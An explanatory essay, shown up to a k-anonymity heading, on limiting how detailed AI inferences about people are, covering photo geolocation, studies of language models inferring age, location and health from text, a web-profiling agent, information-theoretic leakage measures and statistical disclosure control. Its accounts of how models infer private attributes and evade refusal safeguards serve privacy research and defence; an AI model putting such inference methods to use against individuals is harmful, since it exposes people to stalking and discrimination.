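# How much detail an AI should give about a person: output granularity as a way to limit harm

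## What does it mean to limit the detail of an AI's inference about a person?

AI models can infer facts about people that nobody has given them. A language model can estimate a writer's age and income from some forum comments. A model that reads images can often name the region, and sometimes the street, where a photo was taken, even if the photo shows no landmark. The *output granularity* of such an answer is how specific it is. A location can be given as a country, city, street or address, and an age as a decade or an exact year. Limiting the detail means having the model answer less specifically than it could, in the hope that the answer stays useful and does less harm. Statistics offices have long done this with census data, publishing age bands and district totals while keeping the individual forms confidential.

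A stranger uploads a photo of a woman standing outside her home to a chatbot and asks where it was taken. The chatbot could answer "Portugal", "northern Portugal" or "Porto", or it could name the district of Bonfim, a street in Bonfim, or the house number. All six answers may be true, but the stranger can do almost nothing with the name of the country, and could use the house number to go and ring her doorbell.

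### Attribute inference

The chatbot here is performing *attribute inference*, which means deducing a fact about a person that the input does not state, such as location, age, income or health. This differs from memorisation, the older privacy worry about language models, in which a model repeats passages of its training data, including phone numbers. Memorisation endangers only people whose data was in the training set, but a model can infer attributes from any text or picture it is given, even one created after training. Removing a person's records from the training data would therefore not prevent attribute inference.

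*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of language models' ability to infer personal details from text. In its best-known example, a commuter complains online about a nasty intersection and about "waiting for a hook turn". The commuter doesn't mention a city, but GPT-4 answered that the writer lives in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

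The main experiment used 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, hand-labelled for eight attributes: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The labelling took about 112 hours. The labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for hard cases. Nine models then received the comments alone and gave three ranked guesses per attribute. On the 1,066 labels that the humans had marked as at least "quite certain", GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It took roughly a hundredth of the cost and a 240th of the time of human labelling. Removing place names, dates and similar details with a commercial anonymisation tool reduced accuracy on location only from about 86% to about 55%.

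Nobody asked the Reddit users how old they were, so the 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have erred in the same direction as the model. The score also depends on how finely the researchers divided the categories. GPT-4 did worst on income, at 62.5%, but reached 87% when allowed a second guess. It tended to choose "low income" first where the label was "no income", a kind of mistake that would disappear if those two bands were merged.

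Success rates in later studies also depend on how much detail the scoring requires. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reran the 2023 method with GPT-4o, by then an old model, on a benchmark of synthetic user histories and got a success rate of 88.7%. Their scoring accepts an age range that contains the true age, and a location that is correct but less specific than the label. That is a reasonable way to score an attack, but a high success rate then doesn't show how precise the model's inferences were. Results can differ when researchers test levels of detail separately. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about as well as Gemini at sorting Twitter users into broad occupational groups, but got worse when the groups became finer.

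The bigger change since 2023 is that models now search for the material themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts from little more than a name and an affiliation, searches the public web, and assembles a profile with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for under three dollars. They sort its findings by how much work they take: facts a search engine would turn up, facts a single document implies without stating, and facts that emerge only when the agent combines several sources.

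People are poor at judging what a model can infer from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which attributes a model could infer from them. The participants did a little better than chance, and when they tried to rewrite a text to block the inference, they succeeded in 28% of cases. Models' ordinary safeguards don't catch much either, because requests for such inferences look harmless and do not trigger refusals, as Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*.

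### Photo location as a consumer feature

Most people who have encountered attribute inference first-hand probably did so through photos. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, rotate and zoom into a picture while reasoning about it. BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (17 April 2025) described the resulting craze. Ukrainska Pravda's *ChatGPT's new image processing feature sparks viral "reverse location search" trend* relayed reports that users were uploading restaurant menus and finding o3 good at naming cities, landmarks and even individual bars.

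In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes giving o3 a photo of an anonymous house, a bit of road and some hills, taken from a bar in El Granada, California. After nearly seven minutes of cropping and zooming, o3 correctly placed it on the central Californian coast. Its first choice of town, Cambria, was about 200 miles off, and its second was El Granada. Willison later found that o3 had access to his rough location, which may have helped with the second guess, although o3 also gave convincing answers for photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires.

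OpenAI responded to the privacy question by saying that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo*, following the journalist Kelsey Piper in Vox, countered that a stalker needs only the location, not any of that information. For example, a rule against naming the woman in the stranger's photo would not stop the chatbot from identifying her street.

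AI can still infer where a photo was taken. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got a general-purpose model to place about a quarter of ordinary outdoor photos within a kilometre of their true location. In *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues*, Cawley (2026) reported on a tool that does something similar with pictures of household interiors.

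Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a 2026 report by the campaign group and several universities, lists possible harms. The immediate risks it names are covert surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them), discriminatory policing and profiling. Later entries include authoritarian surveillance, threats aimed at women, the sale of inferred location data, and people becoming more reluctant to speak or assemble. The report also lists risks such as membership inference, which is finding out whether a given photo was in a model's training data. Coarser answers about where a photo was taken would do little to reduce risks of that kind.

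### What can be more or less detailed

Place is the easiest dimension to picture because it already has familiar levels of detail. Shi and colleagues count a guess as correct at the continent level if it falls within 2,500 km of the true location, at the country level within 750 km, at the region level within 200 km, at the city level within 25 km and at the street level within 1 km. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometres, an area that in a city like Porto contains thousands of homes, so a correct "street-level" guess is still less precise than the woman's address. Shi and colleagues also found that climate, terrain, vegetation and building density support broad answers, while precise answers rely disproportionately on small local clues.

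Facts other than place also have levels of detail, though the levels are less tidy. An AI could describe the woman as 34, in her thirties, or an adult, and could say she has type 1 diabetes, a chronic illness, or a health condition. Each description is broader than the one before it.

Answers can also be more or less specific about time. "She stood here at some point last summer" and "she leaves this house at eight on weekdays" concern the same doorstep, but only the second helps someone who wants to meet her there. An answer can also describe a group she belongs to instead of her, as when a model gives the typical income in Bonfim rather than estimating hers. Finally, an answer can include a confidence level, such as "Porto, about 80% likely".

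These dimensions vary independently, so "coarse" is ambiguous. An answer that gives only a person's city but also mentions their rare illness and daily timetable is coarse about location but very detailed about health and routine.

### Coarsening, aggregation and thresholds

There are several ways to hold an answer back from full detail.

| Method | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Replaces a specific value with a broader one that contains it | "Porto" in place of the street address |
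| Aggregation | Reports a figure for a group instead of a value for each person in it | The average income in Bonfim in place of an estimate of hers |
| Group-size threshold | Blocks any report about a group with fewer than a set number of people | No income figure for a street with fewer than ten households |
| Confidence threshold | Lets the model state an inference only if its estimated probability of being right exceeds a set value | Name the city only if that probability is above 80% |

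The words "that contains it" in the first row mean that coarsening removes information without adding a falsehood. If the street address is true, "Porto" is true as well. Shi and colleagues' own defence instead uses misdirection. It edits small clues in a photo before the owner posts it, so that a model infers a plausible but wrong place.

People can also make their own writing less specific. In Wang and colleagues' survey, participants most often rewrote text by paraphrasing it, which worked worst. Making the wording more abstract or more ambiguous worked better.

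Refusing to answer is different from limiting detail. A chatbot that declines to discuss where the photo was taken protects the woman's address, but it also withholds "Portugal", which hardly anyone would mind it revealing. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) worry that models may give more detail than the person sharing a photo intended, and they mention a blanket restriction on geolocation as one remedy researchers have proposed.

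Hedging makes an answer sound more cautious but does not limit its detail. "It's hard to be certain, but this could be number 14" still gives a stranger a house number. A stated probability is a little different because, if well calibrated, it adds information. An 80% chance that the address is right helps the stranger decide whether the trip is worth making.

A model can also reveal a fact without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for a user whose stored records point to a sensitive attribute like diabetes. When prompted to protect privacy, three leading models named the attribute in under 1% of cases. A second language model, playing the recipient, read only the message and the reply, yet its top three guesses included the attribute in 16% to 25% of cases, beyond what it guessed from replies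 written without the sensitive records. A case counted if any of five sampled replies gave the attribute away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Revealing details included a request for a mini-fridge for medication. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication, which coarsens the hint.

### Exposure harm and error harm

*Exposure harm* happens when a correct inference about a person reaches someone who should not have it, as when the stranger gets the woman's address and goes there. *Error harm* happens when someone acts on a wrong inference. If the chatbot picks the wrong house, the stranger turns up at the door of a person who was never in the photo.

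Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. The most common reaction was curiosity, but most participants found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Sometimes the inference was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. Sometimes it was accurate, but they wanted it hidden or thought the system shouldn't know it. The sample is small, and participants were looking at inferences about themselves, which is a milder situation than a stranger looking at them.

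Coarsening an answer reduces both harms, at least in simple cases, because the broader answer tells the stranger less and is more likely to be right. If the house is in Porto, then it is in Portugal, so "Portugal" is always at least as probable as "Porto". For example, when o3 guessed the location of Willison's photo, it was right about the coast but wrong about the town.

A confidence threshold limits the harm from wrong answers but not the harm from correct ones. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the model assigns 30% confidence to the street in a photo, 85% to the city and 99% to the country. The most detailed answer that passes is the city. If the next photo shows a street sign and a house number, and the model's confidence in the exact address rises to 95%, the address passes too, and a stranger can learn exactly where the person lives.

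## When is the level of detail what makes an inference harmful?

A coarser answer protects the woman in the photo only if the stranger needs more detail to harm her than other people need for their ordinary purposes. Otherwise, any answer detailed enough for those purposes is also detailed enough for the stranger to harm her. This follows from a theorem in statistics about what people can do with better and worse information.

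### Answers as cells

Before the chatbot replies, the woman's home could be any of several million. The possible replies divide those homes into cells, each containing all the homes that would get the same reply. If the chatbot names streets, each street in Porto has its own cell, and coarsening the reply to the city merges those cells into one.

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about how useful different reports are to someone who has to make a decision. If anyone holding report A could produce report B from it, by merging categories or adding random noise, then A is at least as useful as B for every decision, whatever the person believed beforehand. For example, someone who knows the street can ignore it and act on the city. The converse also holds, so if B can't be produced from A, B is more useful for at least one decision. Many pairs of answers therefore can't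 be ranked, because neither can be produced from the other. "Porto, aged 34" is more useful than "Bonfim, in her thirties" for some decisions and less useful for others.

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, uses the same idea to measure leaks. It describes an attacker by a gain function g, where g(w, x) is what the attacker gains from action w when the truth is x. Let π(x) be the attacker's prior probability for x, and let C(x, y) be the probability that the system outputs y when the truth is x. An attacker who sees the output and then picks the best action can expect to gain:

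```
V = Σ_y  max_w  Σ_x  π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x)
```

The *g-leakage* is V minus what the attacker could expect to gain without seeing any output. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) defines the *refinement order*, in which one system is at least as safe as another if its V is no higher, whatever the prior and gain function. This holds exactly when the safer system's output can be reproduced by post-processing the other's. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) gives this equivalence as the Coriaceous Theorem, which is the security counterpart of Blackwell's result. In terms of cells, as *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) puts it, every distinction in the less informative view is also available in the more informative one.

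The formula also shows when merging two cells leaves someone worse off. With separate cells, a person can choose the best action for each, but after a merge they have to choose one action for both. They lose nothing if the same action was best in both cells. For example, merging the streets of a city doesn't affect a traveller who wants to fly there, because they would book the same flight whichever street the photo shows. It does hinder a stalker, who has to go to a different door for each address.

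The theorem applies equally to attackers and honest users, so coarsening never helps honest users either. Coarsening is justified only if attackers lose more from it than honest users do.

The theorem covers only one person making one decision. More information can leave people worse off when others learn it too. For example, if customers and insurers all find out who will fall ill next year, nobody can insure against it. The theorem also assumes that the recipient understands how coarse the answer is, and some software handles coarse answers poorly, as the app studies below show. Someone who collects several coarse answers can learn more than any one of them reveals, because the cells may overlap in only a single household.

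### The stalker, the traveller and the journalist

Suppose the stranger is a stalker who has time to check ten doors, and that the woman's street has 40 households, her neighbourhood 1,000 and her city 200,000. If every household in the area the AI names looks equally likely to him, his chance of finding her is ten divided by the number of households in that area, capped at 100%.

| Answer | Stalker's chance | Chance if he already knows the neighbourhood | Enough for a traveller choosing a destination? | Enough for a journalist verifying the photo? |
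|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Street | 25% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbourhood | 1% | 1% | Yes | No |
| City | 0.005% | 1% | Yes | No |

The chatbot should name only the city, which is all the traveller needs. This reduces the stalker's chance of success from certainty to one in 20,000.

The journalist's case is harder. Someone has posted the photo as evidence that something happened on a particular street, and the journalist has to check whether it really shows that street. The coarsest answer that would settle this names the street, which gives a stalker a 25% chance of success. The journalist doesn't need the house number, and leaving it out cuts the stalker's chance by three-quarters. But no level of detail serves the journalist and also keeps the stalker's chance at 1%.

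Most of the danger comes from the last steps in narrowing down a location. Going from street to address only quadruples the stalker's chance but adds 75 percentage points, while going from city to neighbourhood multiplies it by 200 but adds less than one point. If the concern is how many women get an unwanted visitor, the increase in percentage points matters more than the multiple, so the house number is the first detail to withhold.

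Suppose he already knows the neighbourhood, perhaps because he once saw her get off a bus there. His chance is then 1% before he asks anything. Neither "Porto" nor the name of the neighbourhood would raise it, so both answers have zero leakage in the terms above. Giving the city instead of the neighbourhood no longer protects her, but withholding the street still does, because learning the street would raise his chance from 1% to 25%.

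The limit of ten doors may also be too low, because the stalker has a picture of the house and doesn't need to knock. He can walk around, or click through street-level imagery, until he sees a matching front door. If he can check 500 houses that way, he is certain to find hers if he knows the street, but has a 50% chance if he knows only the neighbourhood and a 0.25% chance if he knows only the city. A level of detail that was safe when searching was slow may not be safe once it is fast, and AI models make searching through pictures faster.

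The number of households in a cell depends on where the cell is. Android's "approximate" location setting blurs a phone's position to an area of about three square kilometres. That area covers thousands of homes in a city but perhaps ten in farmland, and with ten homes the stalker's chance of finding the person is back to 100%. Android Authority's *Android 16 fixes a big privacy flaw in its 'approximate' location setting* (2025) describes a feature that makes the area larger where few people live, although the outlet could not confirm that Google had switched it on.

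### How much detail do useful services need?

The traveller and the journalist are invented examples, but researchers have measured how much less useful real services become when they get a coarser location. Micinski, Phelps and Foster (2013) tested six Android apps that list nearby places by truncating the user's location, or moving it to a point on a fixed grid. They varied the grid spacing from 100 metres to 50 km and compared each resulting list with the list for the true position, counting the edits needed to turn one into the other and the places that appeared on both. They also calculated how much further a user who always picks the first item would have to travel.

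*Approximate vs. precise location in popular location-based services* (Heitmann, Pagotto and Kray, 2024) reports that most of the apps in the study still gave adequate service at 5 to 20 km. *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* (2014) summarises the same study more cautiously, saying that usefulness held steady for truncation below 5 km and that the tolerable amount depended on the region's population density. Even at 5 km, each grid cell covers 25 square kilometres, which in a city means tens of thousands of homes, so a stalker who could check ten of them would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding the right one.

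Heitmann and colleagues then tested what happens in practice, and the results were much worse. In 2022 one researcher used 36 popular apps, each on an iPhone and an Android phone, in two German cities and a forest, first with precise location and then with approximate. With approximate location, 44.9% of the location functions stopped working, and about three-quarters of the failures were on Android. The researcher could complete only 29.7% of the typical tasks, or 38.1% under a looser standard that accepted, for example, a nearby restaurant instead of the nearest one.

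Most of these failures don't seem to come from a real need for detail. Route planning, which needs an accurate starting point, failed in two-thirds of cases. But functions that only look up information about an area, such as the weather, also failed in about 31% of cases. One weather app showed a loading circle for over a minute. The most common obstacle was a pop-up that required precise location. The same apps failed far less often on the iPhone, so many of the failures seem to come from how developers wrote the apps. The evidence is also limited to one person's tests in 2022.

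Some apps displayed the blurred position as if it were exact. Every app that turned an approximate location into a full street address got the address wrong. Blackwell's theorem doesn't account for this kind of misunderstanding. If someone reads "somewhere in this area" as "this house", the coarse answer can leave both them and the people who live in that house worse off than no answer would.

An app can blur the description of a place as well as its position. Bilogrevic, Huguenin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Predicting Users’ Motivations behind Location Check-Ins* that a check-in on a social network contains both a position and a description of the venue, such as "restaurant". In a later survey that Heitmann and colleagues summarise, Huguenin and others offered users of the check-in app Foursquare coarser versions of both, for example "restaurant" in place of "burger joint", or the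 city without the street. More than 60% of check-ins still served their purpose. Heitmann and colleagues also cite Shejwalkar and others, who argued in 2019 that distance alone is a misleading measure of lost quality, and who in effect used a gain function when they judged a ride-hailing service by the extra time a ride took.

### What people choose to share

When people decide how much to reveal about where they are, they seem to think about usefulness first. Consolvo and colleagues (2005) asked people what they would tell friends, family and colleagues about their location. What mattered most was who was asking, why, and what level of detail would be most useful to that person. Participants then typically gave the most useful detail or nothing. The blog post *Location Disculosure* (2005) quotes the researchers: "We saw no evidence of participants intentionally blurring their location".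 *Location Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides by Kafura (2009), describes a related paper from the same group in which 16 adults answered hypothetical requests at random moments over two weeks, again without any blurring.

This is weaker evidence against coarse answers than it seems. Someone who tells a distant friend "Seattle" and a lunch companion "the corner of 45th" gives the friend less detail, though not to hide anything. The requests were also hypothetical and came from people the participants knew. Someone who distrusts a request from an acquaintance can decline it, and may have little reason to be vague.

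People often choose to share only an approximate location when an app doesn't need a precise one. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 American Android users permission requests from three imaginary apps. Among those who granted access, 90.7% gave a ride-share app their precise location, while 71.3% gave a local news app only an approximate one. However, only 42.9% of participants refused to share their location with a wallpaper app, which has no use for it. The reasons the apps gave for asking made no measurable difference, and only 32% of participants could identify the last reason they had seen. Both researchers work at Google, which makes Android, and the choices were hypothetical.

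People also overestimate how coarse an "approximate" location is. In a 2014 survey of 106 people by Fu and Lindqvist, which Heitmann and colleagues describe, participants assumed that the approximate setting covered a much larger area than it did. The number who thought its protection was inadequate doubled once they saw the real size.

*Exploring End User Preferences for Location Obfuscation* (2010) suggests that people don't want a single level of detail for everything. In the study, 32 people from 12 households recorded their movements by GPS for two months and then looked at the results on a map. Of the five ways of obscuring the data they were offered, they were most comfortable with three, including deleting everything near their home.

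All of these people were deciding about their own location. The woman in the photo made no such decision, so the chatbot has to guess what she would have chosen.

### Traits with no harmless coarse version

An AI can be less specific about where someone lives by giving the street or city instead of the full address. A yes-or-no trait such as pregnancy has no such intermediate levels. The only less detailed statement is that the person is either pregnant or not, which reveals nothing, so coarsening the answer amounts to refusing to give it.

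Adding noise is the only way to avoid this, and Blackwell's theorem covers noise as well as merging. A model could deliberately give the wrong answer some of the time. Suppose 5% of the people it is asked about are pregnant and it answers correctly 75% of the time. Among 10,000 people, 375 of the 500 who are pregnant get a "yes", and so do 2,375 of the 9,500 who are not. A "yes" is then right only about 14% of the time. This reduces exposure harm, but it also gives more than 2,000 people a false label, which is tolerable in an anonymous survey, where only the totals matter, but hard to defend in an answer about a named woman.

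Some traits, such as sexual orientation, have many possible values, but only one distinction among them matters to someone who would use the trait to do harm. A family that would throw out a gay son, or a state that would prosecute him, needs to know only that he is not heterosexual. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018) lists sexual orientation, race, political opinions and imminent suicide attempts among the things Facebook may be able to infer.

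Limiting detail can work even less well for health information, because the helpful user may need more detail than the harmful one. An employer who wants to avoid hiring sick people will turn down an applicant with "a chronic illness" just as readily as one with type 1 diabetes. A doctor has to know whether the diabetes is type 1 or type 2, because the treatments differ. Replacing the diagnosis with "a chronic illness" would hinder the doctor without preventing the employer's discrimination.

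### Recipients who need only a hint

A coarse answer was no safeguard against the stalker who already knew the neighbourhood. Background knowledge can also turn a coarse answer into a precise one. Suppose a manager knows that one member of staff has taken every Thursday afternoon off since March. If an assistant with access to staff messages mentions that someone in the team is having regular hospital treatment, the manager will know who it is, even though the assistant named no one.

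General knowledge can also let someone infer more than they were told. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, describes a man, Smith, who tells his acquaintance Tom that he is on dialysis and sends him some pictures. Smith doesn't know that dialysis implies failing kidneys, but Tom is a doctor and infers the diagnosis from the treatment.

No level of detail is safe against every recipient, because a chatbot's designer doesn't know what each user already knows. It is probably sensible to set the level for a fairly well-informed recipient. A woman's ex-partner is likely to know her city and perhaps her neighbourhood, so an answer limited to her neighbourhood would tell him little. An answer limited to her street could tell him a lot, even if that limit looks moderately safe against strangers. This approach only works for facts, like location, that are less harmful to reveal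 in less detail.

### Contextual integrity

In these last cases the harm depends on who receives the information and what they do with it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, built a theory of privacy around that observation in a 2004 article and a 2009 book. Under this theory, called *contextual integrity*, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or by legal compulsion. The level of detail is part of the type of information, and it doesn't determine by itself whether a flow is acceptable. A patient can properly share a full diagnosis with her doctor, but it would be a breach for the doctor to tell her employer even that she has a chronic illness.

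People's ordinary behaviour fits this fairly well. Consolvo's participants first considered who was asking and why. *The psychology of why people share their smartphone location data* (Petrova, 2026) reports a survey in which adults most often shared their live location with romantic partners, to manage practical logistics. Live tracking is about as detailed as location data gets, but people treat it as a convenience when the right person receives it.

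Yang and colleagues apply the theory to photo location, and argue that any fixed level will be wrong for some pictures. One of their examples is a tourist photo of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. The person who shared it almost certainly doesn't mind people knowing where it was taken, so an answer that stops at the city is needlessly vague. Another is a photo of a political protest, where even a rough location could help somebody identify the people in it. (How well models make such judgements is a matter for a later section.)

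The best reply from those who favour limits on detail is that a chatbot, given only a photo and a question, usually can't tell who will receive the answer or what it is for. The stalker can claim to be a journalist or the woman's worried brother, and a rule that depends on his purpose fails if he lies. A limit on detail works the same way whoever is asking, and when the honest users are travellers, they lose nothing.

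When the honest users are journalists, whether to name the street depends on how many of them are asking compared with how many stalkers. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the street in photos like this one. A hundred are verifying a picture, one is a stalker, and the rest are curious and would be just as happy with the neighbourhood. Naming the street helps the hundred and raises the stalker's chance of finding the woman in his photo by 24 percentage points. Withholding it is then right only if his finding her is more than about 400 times as bad as one failed verification. With ten stalkers, the ratio drops to about 40. People who agree about the harms could therefore still disagree about whether to withhold the street, because they guess differently about who is asking.

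The reply is strong against rules based on what a user claims, but weaker against rules based on what the photo shows, because the user can't hide a visible protest or child's face by lying. The annotators who judged Yang and colleagues' photos used that kind of evidence to choose between giving no location, a city or country, or an exact place. Contextual judgement and setting a level of detail therefore conflict only if the level has to be the same for every picture.

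### A right to reasonable inferences

Contextual integrity relies on existing norms, but people may not have settled norms about what a machine should infer from their shopping or holiday photos. Wachter and Mittelstadt raise a related worry in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). European regulators judge fairness partly by what people can reasonably expect, but a practice can become common without being justified. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require whoever draws a risky inference to justify it.

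They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over which data an organisation collects but very little over the conclusions it draws, so they call inferences "economy class" personal data. They propose a right covering "high-risk inferences", meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions, such as a prediction that someone will default on a loan. Either condition would be enough, although they leave open whether the law should require both.

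Before using such inferences at scale, an organisation would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The first requirement includes weighing the damage to privacy or reputation against the expected benefit, which Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want the organisation to do alone. Afterwards, the person could contest the inference and supply further information, but the organisation would still decide whether to change it.

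Limiting detail doesn't fix an inference that was unreasonable to begin with. If an insurer infers depression from someone's typing speed, recording it as "a health risk" doesn't make the inference reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a former German rule on credit scoring that barred lenders from basing a prediction solely on a person's address, such as the postcode. The objection was to judging people by their postcode, even though it is a fairly coarse fact about where they live.

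Mainz argues that such inferences do not violate privacy rights. His Inference Principle holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If Smith chose to tell Tom about the dialysis, and Tom learned what dialysis implies from a textbook, neither step wronged Smith, and Mainz finds it hard to see how drawing the conclusion could. He adds that if it did, merely having a thought could violate someone's rights. The opposing argument is that if looking inside a private safe with an X-ray machine is a violation, then inferring its contents with similar reliability may be one too.

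The dispute matters less for a chatbot. Tom kept his conclusion to himself, but a chatbot that names the woman's street has told someone else, so its conclusion can't be excused as a private thought. The stalker's chance of finding her is also 25% whether or not anyone violated a right.

Defenders of limits on detail can reply that the right Wachter and Mittelstadt propose fits a bank or an insurer, which draws the same kind of inference about thousands of customers and can file a justification for it. The stranger with the photo is a private person with one question, and the woman will probably never learn that he asked. She can't contest an answer she doesn't know about, and he may be at her door by the time she finds out. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), on an American law journal's site, finds that even when companies draw the inferences, people in the United States still have little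 ability to see or challenge what systems conclude about them. A limit on detail takes effect before the answer reaches anyone, without the woman having to do anything.

Where people can contest an inference, though, a less detailed one may be harder to disprove. A rental contract can easily disprove "She lives at number 14", but it is much less clear what document would disprove "higher-risk customer".

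## What protection do group-size rules, rounding and k-anonymity give?

Anyone who limits the detail of an answer has to decide how many people the answer should fit. Statistical agencies have long faced this decision because their published tables of counts describe real people, some with unusual combinations of characteristics. Their basic protection is the group-size threshold, a minimum number of people for any published figure. Computer scientists later added k-anonymity for files that contain a separate record for each person. Researchers have found ways around both, some of which would also work on a chatbot's answers.

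### Minimum counts

sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of a handbook for statistical agencies, has an example with 70 people in one area, exactly one of whom is a single woman. A neighbour can find her in the table, but learns nothing from it, having already known that she was single. A second table then breaks down the same 70 people by working hours, and the only single woman is in the lowest band, 15 hours a week or less. Now the neighbour has learned something new.

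A count of two is also risky, because each of the two people can rule themselves out and so identify the other. For this reason, *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for producers of official statistics in Britain, treats counts of one and two as usually unsafe. A British law of 1947 sets the minimum count for business statistics at five.

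A minimum count doesn't fully protect totals and averages, because one contributor can dominate them. Suppose five firms in a town have sales of 900, 60, 20, 12 and 8, and an agency publishes the total, 1,000. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 60 and learn that the largest sold at most 940, which is within 5% of the true figure. British agencies therefore also require that the amount left after removing the largest contributors be at least a set percentage of the largest contribution. Here, removing the top two firms leaves 40, about 4% of 900, which is below the typical minimums of 10% to 20% given in the guidance. Similarly, the average income on a street can reveal roughly how much a famous footballer who lives there earns.

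When a count is too small, the guidance recommends merging categories (coarsening) first. Agencies can also publish figures for larger areas. For survey tables, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) suggests a minimum population of 50,000.

### Top-coding and rounding

*Top-coding* merges everything above a cap into one open-ended category, such as "90 or over" for age. The survey guidance has a table of households by number of working members. In the sample, 45 households had four workers, 14 had five, and one had six or more. The published table hides that one household by combining all 60 into "four or more". A cap at "five or more" would also have hidden it, unless another publication gave a separate figure for five. Blanking out the last row wouldn't have worked, because anyone who knew the sample size could have calculated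 the missing figure.

Rounding replaces every count in a table, usually with the nearest multiple of a base such as 5 or 10. With a base of 5, a published zero means the true count is 0, 1 or 2. The preferred base in British guidance for the number of people surveyed is 10, because a zero could then stand for more possible counts.

Readers can sometimes undo simple rounding. In an example from the sdcTools handbook, an area has three men and three women, and the published table rounds to the nearest 5, showing 5 men, 5 women and 5 people in total. Any count from 3 to 7 rounds to 5, so there must be at least three men and three women, but no more than seven people. The only possibilities are three of each, three men and four women, or four men and three women. The handbook advises against this kind of rounding for protecting confidentiality.

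One common alternative is random rounding, in which the agency rounds up or down by chance, with odds that keep the counts right on average. For example, with a base of 3, a count of 1 becomes 0 two-thirds of the time and 3 otherwise. Another is controlled rounding, in which the agency chooses all the rounded values together so that rows and columns still add up, which leaves no inconsistencies to exploit. The handbook describes this as generally the most effective method for tables of counts, but it is hard to compute for tables as large as a census's.

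If an agency made a new random change to a count each time someone requested it, people could ask repeatedly and average the results to estimate the true count. The Australian Bureau of Statistics solved this by giving each person's record a fixed random number and using the sum of the numbers for everyone in a count to choose the change. The same group of people then gets the same change in every table. A chatbot that randomly altered the figures it gave would need something similar, because users can easily ask again.

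### Suppression

If an agency can't merge categories without making the table useless, it can hide individual cells. But a reader may be able to recover a hidden cell from the totals. Here is an invented table of patients in three districts:

| District | Diabetes | Asthma | Epilepsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 14 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Centre | 11 | 16 | 8 | 35 |
| South | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
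| Total | 45 | 37 | 18 | 100 |

The agency wants to hide the two epilepsy patients in North. If it hides only that cell, a reader can subtract 14 and 9 from the row total of 25 and get 2. If it also hides the 9, the row no longer gives the answer, but the column does, because 18 minus 8 minus 8 is 2. So the agency has to hide another cell in the epilepsy column, such as the 8 in Centre. A reader could recover that one from Centre's row, so the 16 has to go as well:

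| District | Diabetes | Asthma | Epilepsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 14 | hidden | hidden | 25 |
| Centre | 11 | hidden | hidden | 35 |
| South | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 37 | 18 | 100 |

The number of epilepsy patients in North could now be anything from 0 to 10. Hiding the extra cells is called *secondary suppression*, and here it meant hiding three harmless figures to protect one sensitive one. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* gives a similar example and describes the general problem as choosing the extra cells so that the table loses as little information as possible. The loss can still be large, and the British survey guidance suggests considering whether to release a table at all if more than 60% of it has to be hidden. Suppression also doesn't stop people from comparing overlapping tables, which the next section covers.

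Even a table without any small counts can expose people. In another of sdcTools' examples, all six married people in an area work full time. Anyone who knows that a resident is married therefore knows that they work full time, without identifying which of the six they are. The handbook calls this kind of disclosure "a much neglected threat", and it is also the main weakness of k-anonymity.

### k-anonymity

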